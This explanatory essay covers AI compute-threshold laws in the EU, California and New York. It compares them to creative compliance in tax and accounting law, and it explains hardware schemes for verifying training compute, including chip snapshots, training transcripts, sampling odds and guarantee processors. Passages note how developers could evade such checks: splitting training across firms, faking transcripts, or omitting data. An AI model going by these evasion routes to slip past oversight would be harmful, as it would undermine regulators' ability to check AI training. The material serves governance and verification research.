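# Letter and Spirit in AI Training Rules: What Automated Hardware Checks Cannot Detect

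## How AI training is measured and regulated by computing power

Several governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through laws that set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties or limits apply. The European Union and California have such laws in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm.

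Researchers are designing hardware checks, which are automated tests of what AI chips are, where they are and what they are doing. An outsider could use these checks to confirm a company's account of its training. But a company can pass a check and still defeat the purpose of the rule it enforces. For example, it might train a model within every limit on monitored chips, then continue training it on unmonitored chips. How serious this problem is depends on what "training", "model" and "capability" mean in a given rule, and on how much of that meaning automated checks can detect.

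### Models, chips and the stages of training

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as numeric values, called parameters, arranged in a certain way, called the architecture. Engineers call the numbers in a trained model its weights. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it, take it to another country and run the model there.

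Training sets the values of a model's parameters, or weights. A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computer predicts the next token, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, repeats this over trillions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning is any further training that changes the weights. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers to a task and the training process makes answers like the good ones more likely.

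Inference means running the finished model to get outputs, which does not change its weights. Distillation means training one model on outputs that another, usually stronger, model produced through inference.

An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of simple arithmetic steps at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for computer graphics. Nvidia's H100 is a common reference point. A single chip would take too long to train a large model, so developers link thousands of them in a data centre over a fast network to form a cluster. They can use the same cluster for pre-training one month and inference the next.

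### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Training compute is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which chip makers quote in FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled. The chip's rating would then be the car's speed.

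Two ways of estimating the total appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). One starts from the design of the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The formula fits dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the estimate for those models has to be based on that fraction.

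The example used throughout is an imaginary dense model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other method starts from the machines:

training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for the H100. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 40% of that. Ten thousand chips then perform 4 × 10^18 per second, and training the example model takes nine million seconds, or about 104 days. That is 25 million chip-hours. Heim and Koessler assume a rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they call rather optimistic.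 At that price, renting the chips costs $45 million, excluding salaries.

To check the estimate based on parameters and tokens, an outsider would need figures from inside the company. For the estimate based on hardware, an outsider could observe the number of chips and days and find the peak speed on the data sheet, but utilisation is hard to see from outside. An inspector can still calculate an upper limit without it. At the Commission's peak speed, ten thousand H100s running at full utilisation for 104 days could perform at most 8.9 × 10^25 operations, so the run could not have reached 10^26, the threshold in Californian law. However, the H100 works about twice as fast when it calculates with shorter, 8-bit numbers, and the Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision. With 8-bit arithmetic, the limit rises to roughly 1.8 × 10^26, and the inspector can no longer rule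 out that the run reached the threshold. The calculation also assumes that the inspector has seen all the chips.

### Why regulators chose compute

Legislators worry about the harm that a capable model could do, but neither capability nor harm is easy to write into a statute as a number. Rules therefore use training compute, which can be measured, as a proxy. Heim and Koessler set out the case for this approach in detail.

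Heim and Koessler start from the scaling laws, which are observed relationships between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of its prediction error. Models trained with more compute have lower loss, and models with lower loss tend to perform better on real tasks. More capable models are more dangerous in the wrong hands, and more people come to depend on them, so a failure does more harm. Heim and Koessler concede that this link from compute to risk is perhaps the most controversial part of their case, as well as the most important.

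Regulating AI training by computing power has practical advantages. A company that books tens of thousands of chips for months has to know roughly how much computation it will use before training starts. A regulator can therefore impose duties during training, such as protecting the weights against theft, whereas a capability test has to wait until there is a model to test. Training costs rise in step with compute, so a high threshold exempts start-ups and university laboratories.

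Heim and Koessler also argue that training compute is a hard measure to evade. A developer might tune a model to score just under a benchmark threshold while keeping most of its real abilities. Cutting training compute, with the architecture and algorithm held fixed, makes the model less capable and so less of a concern. This is a good argument about developers who use less compute, but it does not cover a developer who uses just as much and has less of it counted. The value of a hardware check depends largely on whether it can distinguish these two cases.

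Outsiders could also check how much computing power a developer uses. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how many a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's data or model design. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* gives three more reasons why computing power is suited to outside checks. Large-scale training needs big clusters, which are easier to notice than data or algorithms. Chips cannot be copied like software, which is also why governments can apply export controls to them. And a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so a verification scheme would need the consent of relatively few firms.

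Compute is still not a good measure of danger, because it correlates only imperfectly with loss, as loss does with capability and capability with risk. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should serve as an "initial filter" to identify models that need closer examination, and that evaluations of those models should then determine which safety measures they need. Pistillo and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but Heim is an author of both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the papers had no author in common.

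### The rules and what they trigger

Four training-compute thresholds matter in late 2026, two of them European. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines set the other at 10^23 FLOP, as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. A model above 10^23 FLOP that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, does not count as general-purpose.

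| Rule | Line | Status | Main duties above the line | Who works out the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicative, from the Commission's guidelines), for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | The provider |
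| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | As above | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | The provider, who sends the estimate to the Commission |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | Transparency reports and incident reports; a published safety framework for large developers | The developer, with no duty to file it |
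| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California, plus registration for large developers | The developer |

The EU presumes that a model above its 10^25 line has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The Commission expects the provider, the company that puts the model on the market, to estimate the total computation before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is over the line, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is under the line, the provider should keep tracking the total throughout the model's life. A separate test applies to companies that modify another company's model.

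The provider can contest the presumption, but it must prove that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. The European threshold therefore works much as Heim and Koessler would like, as an initial filter that better evidence can override in either direction.

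Under the non-binding guidelines, providers may use any estimation method if they judge the result accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true number was 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The example model, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would be well above the threshold even with a 30% error.

EU legislators amended the AI Act in May 2026, mainly postponing the rules for high-risk applications. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) still lists 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since that date the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

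California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher. If the largest training runs keep growing about fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler give, they will grow tenfold in about twenty months. Any model above the threshold is a "frontier model" by definition, and the law has no procedure like Europe's for contesting this. The developer must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law protects whistleblowers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties.

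The example model, trained on 10,000 chips, passes the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP on day 29 and finishes at about a third of SB 53's threshold of 10^26. Its developer would have to notify the Commission and carry out a programme of risk assessment, but would have no obligations for this model under SB 53.

New York copied California's threshold and revenue test, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers there will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The governor of Illinois signed an AI law in July 2026, and ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) lists yearly independent audits among its requirements. The Illinois law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). In December 2026, a California senator introduced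 SB 27, which would cap the share of computing power that a very large developer may use for frontier AI research and development.

The 10^26 threshold comes from two earlier American measures, neither of which is in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about any model they were training or planning to train above that threshold, to report how they protected the weights, and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. California's SB 1047 began with the same number. Pistillo and colleagues note that by the time the legislature passed it, the threshold also required a computing cost above $100 million, and the bill had a second threshold, of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, for fine-tuning a model it already covered. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and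 signed the milder SB 53 a year later.

### Company estimates and outside checks

All of these laws depend on the company's own calculation of its training compute. In Europe, the provider at least sends its figure to an authority that can ask questions and impose fines. In California, the developer decides for itself whether it has passed the threshold, and if it decides it hasn't, it doesn't have to tell anyone.

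In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing SB 53 and similar laws, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach of these laws. Because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to verify their claims. Verification has so far lagged behind disclosure. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that the disclosures come mainly from the developers themselves and that Californian law does not require developers to undergo audits. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification.

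Hardware could in principle supply the missing evidence, but no law in the table requires it to. The UN board's brief describes tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors that engineers could add to existing clusters, and future chips that could attest to the computation they perform. Experts disagree widely about the prospects. Optimists say that reaching production at scale could take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think a system fit for use between rival states is impossible.

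The board sees companies that rent out computing power as a nearer-term option. A developer would notify its government before a large training run, and the cloud company would confirm that notice before providing the chips. A second party would then back the developer's figure, except when the developer uses its own data centres, as Google does to train its models.

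## What it means to keep the letter of a rule and defeat its spirit

Even if a second party confirms a developer's compute figure, the developer may have arranged its training to keep the figure low. People have done much the same with taxable income and company debts for decades, and the legal literature on judging such conduct is older than any AI law.

McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, describes four ways of responding to a tax bill. Some people pay willingly, some complain but pay, and others break the law, for instance by inventing expenses. People who can afford good lawyers may instead rearrange their affairs so that the tax no longer applies to them, which McBarnet calls creative compliance. For example, British employers owe national insurance contributions on wages, so financial firms began to pay part of their staff's salaries as large bonuses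 in shares, on which no contributions were due. When the government extended the charge to commodities traded on a recognised exchange, the firms switched to fine wine, which staff could also sell at once for cash.

Creative compliance is conduct that satisfies the text of a rule while defeating its purpose. Recognizing it requires knowing both what the text covers and what the purpose is. Legal philosophers disagree about whether anyone can read the text without already having a purpose in mind.

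### Vehicles in the park

The best-known example is in Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), where a rule forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the plain cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In the penumbra, someone has to decide whether the word applies, because logic alone cannot settle it. The word "training" also has a core and a penumbra. Pre-training a new model is in the core, but running an older model to write practice text for the new one is more doubtful, unless the rule mentions it.

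Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the easy cases depend on purpose. He asked whether the rule would forbid local patriots from mounting a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. He also imagined a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning nods off sitting upright. Another man has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law, and he clearly thought not.

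Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, agrees with Fuller that following a rule's words can give the wrong answer, but thinks Fuller was wrong about language, because words carry a meaning of their own. The truck is a puzzle only because it is a vehicle; nobody would ask whether the rule forbids a bed of poppies. Each legal system chooses what officials should do when the words give the wrong answer, and Hart later accepted that a system could let purpose decide what belongs in the core. A New York court faced that choice in 1889, when a man who had murdered his grandfather claimed his inheritance under the will. The judges agreed that the words of the statute gave him the property, but the majority refused to let him have it.

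A rule's text and its purpose can lead to different results because rules are generalisations, as Schauer (1991) explains in *Rules and the Rule of Law*. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it covers too much, because it excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds, and too little, because it admits some reckless adults. An official who ignores the age limit whenever it fits badly is treating it as a rule of thumb. It works as a rule only if officials follow it even when it gives the wrong result. Similarly, a compute threshold covers too much when it catches a large but harmless model, and too little when a dangerous model falls below it. Creative compliance means deliberately doing something that the rule was meant to prevent but its text does not cover.

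Lawmakers can avoid fixed lines by writing a standard, such as "drive safely", instead of a rule, such as "drive no faster than 55 miles per hour". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is set. Lawmakers set a rule's content before anyone acts, while a court or an official sets a standard's content afterwards, when judging what someone did. The EU's 10^25 FLOP line is a rule, while the EU's test of "high-impact capabilities" is closer to a standard.

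### Conduct that looks similar

A breach violates the text of a rule, whether or not anyone hides it. Volkswagen's emissions software was a concealed breach, though people often describe it as gaming a test. American regulators measured the nitrogen oxides from diesel cars in a laboratory. Volkswagen's software detected the test and ran the emission controls fully only during it, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The law banned such "defeat devices" outright, so the cars broke the rule even though they passed the test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and in 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

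If the law had required only that a car pass the laboratory test, the same software would have been creative compliance. The road measurements would then have revealed a polluting car but no offence. Regulators can expose a concealed breach with better measurement, but they usually need a better rule to stop creative compliance.

In practice, it can be hard to tell breaking a rule from keeping its letter while defeating its spirit. The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, hid its debts in separate legal entities, and prosecutors charged some of its executives with fraud. Yet many of its devices were standard business practice, according to McBarnet's *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?* (2010). At a 2002 meeting of the US Bond Market Association, a member asked how to help the market distinguish "what we do and what Enron did", and the chairman of the federal securities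 regulator had no ready answer.

A company can also fall below a rule's computation threshold through ordinary efficiency. A developer that finds a better algorithm uses less computation, and it would have wanted that algorithm even if there were no threshold.

Exemptions are harder to judge, because the text allows people to use them. When Britain proposed value added tax on heating fuel, some university residences sold their boilers to a separate company but left them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax and sold the residence hot water, which was untaxed. A household that pays no tax on its tap water benefits from the same exemption, but has not rearranged anything to qualify. Similarly, a developer of a speech-transcription model makes honest use of the European exemption for narrow models. A developer that released a general model and labelled it a transcription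 tool would not meet even the literal terms of that exemption.

Someone can also break the letter of a rule and claim to have kept to its spirit, as Fuller's dozing passenger could. Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson (2023), in *Creative Non-compliance*, studied people who did this under Britain's Covid-19 lockdown rules.

### The charge and its premises

To accuse a company of creative compliance is to assert four things:

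1. The rule has a purpose that an outsider can find.
2. The company's conduct stays within the text.
3. The conduct defeats the purpose.
4. The company could have known that it would.

Critics of the first premise point out that a law rarely has a single purpose. Legislators vote for the same text for different reasons, and the text records their compromise. A compute threshold is meant to catch dangerous models, but a high one also exempts small developers, and a fixed number lets everyone know in advance whom the law covers. A company below the threshold can argue that the legislature meant to exempt it. Schauer takes this possibility seriously and asks how strongly we should presume that lawmakers exclude whatever they fail to include.

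Fuller's essay contains a good reply. The park rule may protect quiet or it may protect people out for a stroll, but a noisy car defeats both purposes, so nobody has to choose between them. Accusing someone of defeating a rule's spirit is safe when the conduct defeats every plausible purpose of the rule, and weak when it serves one of them. Lawmakers can also state what a number stands for, as the EU did when it tied its threshold to high-impact capabilities. California's "frontier model" label leaves more room for argument about what the number is meant to capture.

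As for the second premise, a company's claim to have stayed within the text is often untested. McBarnet argues that nobody can know whether a scheme is lawful until a court has ruled on it, and that many schemes survive because nobody contests them. Even a company that loses in court tends to escape the penalties and stigma of fraud, because it can show that it tried to apply the law. Californian developers currently face little risk of a challenge, because a company that reads the threshold in its own favour need not tell the state.

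One objection to the third premise is that a numerical limit invites people to stay below it. A driver who does 54 where the limit is 55 has not cheated anyone. Speed itself contributes to the danger of driving, so that driver is a little safer than one doing 60. Training compute, however, is a proxy, and proxies are subject to Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) quote a similar remark by Jón Danielsson and warn that loose counting rules would give developers a strong incentive for creative compliance.

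Goodhart's law applies here because researchers observed the link between compute and capability among developers who had no legal reason to keep their compute low. Once duties depend on the compute count, developers have a reason to seek capability from sources that the count leaves out, and the old statistics no longer describe them. The link need not vanish, because it is partly causal. As Heim and Koessler argue, a developer that cuts compute and changes nothing else gets a weaker model. Staying below the threshold therefore defeats the rule's purpose only when the developer gets the missing capability another way.

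A company that designed its conduct around the rule can hardly deny the fourth premise. Banking lawyers described the routine openly in McBarnet's interviews, which predate the 2008 banking crisis. Traders found out what clients wanted, worked out the pricing, and then asked what legal hurdles stood in the way. If the law was inconvenient, one interviewee said, "the lawyer must get round it".

"Could have known" is too broad a condition, because a developer with a better algorithm could also know that its powerful model had fallen below the threshold. In *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, Buell argues that the law should identify evasive actors by their state of mind, and notes that courts already do something like this when they ask whether a person acted in good faith. On that view, the fourth premise should be the stronger claim that the company acted in order to escape the rule. A practical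 test is whether the conduct would have made sense if the rule had not existed.

Companies can prepare for that question too. In the *Ramsay* case of the early 1980s, British judges rejected a circular set of transactions that created an artificial tax loss, remarking that it was "all over by lunch" and had no business purpose. Planners of later schemes spread the transactions over a longer period and gave them a business purpose, which they recorded in the minutes.

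### Blame, punishment and legal certainty

Even if all four premises hold, punishing the company is a serious step, because it read the law and complied with its wording. Montana once told drivers only to be "reasonable and prudent", without setting a numerical speed limit, and the state's Supreme Court struck the provision down in 1998. Schauer argues that people sometimes have to live with a rule's bad results, because the alternative is to let judges, bureaucrats and police officers change its wording whenever they think, perhaps mistakenly, that they know better.

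Extending a rule seems to require more authority than making an exception to it. Schauer's example is a restaurant with a "no dogs" sign. A waiter who admits a well-behaved guide dog assumes less power than one who cites the same sign to turn away a customer's pig. A regulator who wants to stop creative compliance is in the second waiter's position, because the rule has to be extended to conduct its words don't cover.

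Buell replies that legality does not require lawmakers to write narrow prohibitions and then tolerate evasion. But he sees drawbacks in the usual remedies. Repeatedly issuing new narrow rules is very burdensome, and lawmakers may still fail to keep up with evaders, as the British government did with shares and wine. Broad standards give enforcers too much discretion and expose some people to penalties they do not deserve.

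Punishment is also only one possible response. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, found that people hold someone culpable for violating the spirit of a law even when they have not broken its letter. Public criticism on that basis does not reduce legal certainty. Neither does changing the rule for the future, or using a power that the law announced in advance, such as the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold or an anti-avoidance clause. A well-founded charge of creative compliance justifies these responses, but not a fine under a text that gave the company no warning.

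### Four developers with the same figure

A hypothetical rule sets a threshold of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's. A company that uses more than this to train a model must let outsiders test the model for dangerous capabilities before release. The rule is meant to ensure that somebody tests models as capable as the example model, which takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Four developers each submit a figure of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

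| Developer | What it did | Within the text? | Purpose defeated? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trained on 7.5 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, to avoid the tests | Yes | No, the model is weaker | Compliance |
| B | Found a method that gives the full capability for half the computation | Yes | Yes, because the line is in the wrong place | Efficiency |
| C | Did half the training and passed the weights to a second firm, which did the rest | Yes | Yes | Creative compliance, if avoiding the tests was the reason |
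| D | Did all the training and reported half | No | Yes | Breach |

Developer A has the worst motive of the three that obeyed the text, but it has done nothing wrong. It wanted to avoid the tests, and it accepted a less capable model to do so. Halving the computation may not halve the capability, so the weaker model could still be dangerous, but that is an objection to the threshold the legislature set. A would have done something wrong if it had made up the lost capability in a way that the computation count did not include.

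Developer B leaves the public worse protected than A does, since a model as capable as the original example reaches users untested. But B's method would make sense even without the rule, because halving the computation saves about $22 million at the rental price used earlier. B may well have a moral duty to test a model it knows to be dangerous, but that duty does not come from the threshold. The regulator should lower the threshold or assess capabilities directly.

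Splitting the work, as C did, saves no computation. The two firms together still use all 25 million chip-hours, and they also have to coordinate. Without the rule, they would have no obvious reason to split the work unless neither had enough chips to do it alone. In that case they would be honest partners with an arrangement the rule happened not to cover. Casper and colleagues would cover both kinds of partnership by counting several legal entities in a formal collaboration as a single developer, so the regulator would not have to investigate motives.

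C's arrangement resembles what accountants in the 1980s called an orphan subsidiary. British law required a parent company to include a subsidiary's debts in its accounts. A company counted as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half its equity or controlled the composition of its board. To stay outside this definition, the parent took exactly half the shares and its bank took the other half. Each appointed half the directors, but the parent's directors had twice as many votes, so the parent controlled every decision while keeping the debts out of its accounts.

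Developer D has broken the rule. Its figure is 50% too low, beyond the 30% margin that the European guidelines allow for honest estimates.

### Why a machine can test only the text

Suppose a perfectly accurate meter counts every operation on all the chips these firms own. It exposes D, because it reads 3.6 × 10^25 and the company reported half that. For A, B and C it reads 1.8 × 10^25. These three differ in how capable the model is, why the company acted, and what happened to the weights afterwards, and the meter measures none of these.

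An automated check compares a reading with a limit. Before it can do so, legislators have to turn their purpose into text, and engineers have to turn the text into a quantity that a sensor can measure. The purpose can be lost in either step. Under Fuller's rule against sleeping in a railway station, a device that detected sleep would pick out the passenger who had nodded off and miss the man with a blanket and pillow who was still awake. A more accurate device would make the same mistake more reliably.

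Some legal text sets no measurable quantity. For example, no sensor measures whether a developer has mitigated a risk adequately. In Kaplow's terms, this requirement is a standard, which gets its content after the event, so engineers have no limit to program in beforehand. Hart's point about labels also applies, because a machine can sort cases in the penumbra only if a person has already decided how to sort them and has found something measurable that tracks the decision. A legislature could decide, for example, that computation on the same weights counts towards one model even when the weights change hands. A check that could follow the weights between firms would then catch C.

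Automated enforcement requires precise definitions and fixed thresholds, but McBarnet found that creative compliance works best against exactly those. Broader wording makes evasion harder, but people have to apply it, and it can still be evaded. In 1989, for example, Parliament widened the definition of a subsidiary to cover companies over which a parent actually exercised a dominant influence. Some companies responded by setting up joint ventures owned equally by two partners and claiming that neither partner was in control.

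## What a hardware check can prove

To enforce a compute threshold, an inspector has to learn how much work a developer's chips did and which model that work produced. Sensors can establish part of this directly, but the rest requires the developer's cooperation, a re-run of some of the training, or a mathematical proof. The table lists six claims an automated check might support, from easiest to hardest.

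| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| This chip exists | An inspector reads its serial number | Whether anyone uses it |
| It is busy | Power draw | What kind of work it is doing |
| It is training | Patterns in power, memory use and network traffic | How much training it has done |
| It did this much work | Operation counters, or chip-hours | Whether the work went into one model or several |
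| It ran this program on this data | Logged traces that someone re-runs, or a cryptographic proof | Which model the developer then released |
| The resulting model is the one declared | A match between the released weights and the training record | What the model can do, and why the developer made it |

Proving a harder claim usually proves the easier ones too. For example, a verifier, meaning the government or outside body that checks a developer's account, can calculate the number of operations from the program and the data, but cannot work out the program from the number of operations.

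Evidence for the easier claims already exists. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews twenty hardware mechanisms and notes that data centres meter their power and that the H100 counts its own floating-point operations. But engineers designed those counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak evidence against a dishonest owner. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compared the current a GPU drew with recordings of declared work, but this did not fully separate declared inference from a hidden job running alongside it.

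Hardware readings do not show what a model can do or what its developer wanted it for. A data centre can run a test on a model and certify the score, but someone has to choose the test and decide what the score means.

Compliance with a threshold is also harder to prove than the completion of a safety test, because the developer has to show that something didn't happen. If it says it stayed below 10^25 FLOP, it has to show that no further training happened anywhere, so the verifier needs an explanation for nearly everything the developer's chips did.

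### Snapshots and training records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, sets out a scheme on which several later designs build. (Chinchilla was a language model from the company DeepMind.) The scheme relies on hashes. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically construct a second file with the same one. A developer that hands over a hash has therefore committed itself to a file without revealing it. The scheme works as follows:

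1. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory. It stores a hash of this snapshot where the developer cannot alter it.
2. The developer keeps the snapshots and a training transcript, which consists of the data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights saved along the way, called checkpoints. It gives the verifier hashes of the transcript.
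3. An inspector picks chips at random from a list of all those the developer owns, confirms their serial numbers, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to that snapshot. The verifier re-runs a few stretches of training between checkpoints and compares the results.
5. Once satisfied that the transcript is genuine, the verifier examines it for whatever the rule concerns, such as total compute or the kind of data.

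The re-runs happen on a "trusted cluster", an isolated set of chips that both sides trust, so the developer's data and weights never reach the verifier directly.

The snapshot links the developer's paperwork to the hardware. It contains millions or billions of numbers, and a developer would probably find it very hard to invent a different training history that ends in exactly those numbers. Shavit calls this difficulty plausible but leaves the proof to future work. Because hardware varies slightly, re-running a stretch of training never gives exactly the same weights, so the verifier has to accept an approximate match. Researchers have built fake transcripts that pass earlier versions of this test.

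Shavit also considers a developer that reports one long run as several short ones, each starting from the previous run's final weights. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short number, called a seed. In the earlier example, developer C did half the training and passed the weights to a second firm. That firm could not regenerate its starting weights from a seed, so its transcript would have to include C's half. But fine-tuning always starts from existing weights, so lawmakers would still have to decide when earlier training counts towards a model's total.

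Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* presents a way to test a training transcript that takes less computation than re-running the training. Just after a model trains on a batch of text, it predicts that text unusually well, and the effect then fades. In experiments with GPT-2 and other small language models, the effect peaked at the checkpoint immediately after the batch. A verifier can therefore check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data that the developer says came just before it, and re-run only the suspicious segments. The developer must also derive the random seed from the dataset, so that it cannot tailor the data to steer the weights towards a chosen result.

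These tests can use as little as 1.3% of the original training compute, and they caught every transcript attack published by then. Choi and colleagues do not claim that the tests would defeat attacks nobody has thought of yet. A developer could also leave a few items out of its declared data with little risk of detection, so the method suits rules about the bulk of a dataset better than a ban on a small amount of dangerous material.

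A verifier who relies on the whole scheme must trust the firmware, the inspectors' ability to spot tampering, the trusted cluster and the list of chips. Shavit's scheme would also have to exempt some chips, because firmware cannot reliably tell training from other heavy computation. In April 2026, Ansari still rated proof of training as needing research and development, a rating that means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

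### How many records to check

Random sampling keeps the cost of such schemes down. Suppose 1% of a developer's records are false. A record drawn at random is true with probability 0.99, and 300 of them are all true with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million. The share of false records does matter. If 0.1% are false, 300 checks find at least one only 26% of the time. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would raise that to 96%.

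The formula assumes that the verifier recognises every false record it examines. If it recognises only half of them, the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%. A test that wrongly flags one honest record in a thousand will raise at least one false alarm in about a quarter of 300-record audits. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a mismatch alone does not show whether the cause was cheating or a random memory error. A developer that can blame every alarm on a malfunction has less reason to fear the audit.

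Shavit applies similar arithmetic to chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those 10,000 will have saved at least one within 30 days, so about 9.5% of the company's chips will hold a snapshot from the run. An inspector who checks 24 of the company's chips at random then has a 1 − 0.905^24, or about 91%, chance of finding at least one such snapshot.

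Smaller runs use fewer chips and are harder to catch. Shavit calculates how many chips a verifier would have to inspect each year for a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden run, assuming the owner has 100,000 H100s and spreads the run over a year. A run the size of GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would require about 24,300 inspections. A run just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 would require 771, and one slightly above California's 10^26 would require only 60. Shavit also estimates that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of around 10^25 FLOP anywhere in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The number of inspectors needed would grow roughly in proportion to the world's total computing power.

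A snapshot from early in a forbidden run looks just like one from a legal run that stopped before reaching the limit, so Shavit's calculation covers only runs of at least twice the legal limit. To catch smaller excesses, a verifier has to use a lower threshold and inspect more chips.

All these probabilities concern false records. A developer that keeps to the letter of the rule submits true records, and a sample of any size will confirm them. Sampling deters cheating when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. Creative compliance may carry no penalty, in which case sampling does not deter it.

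### A second processor beside the chip

Shavit's scheme depends on firmware running on the AI chip itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an alternative called flexHEG, which adds a separate "guarantee processor". A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world and has access to all the data and instructions going in or out. It can check this traffic against a set of rules and sign the result with a secret key. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a detector wipes the key, so the device can no longer sign anything. An optional mechanism would also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

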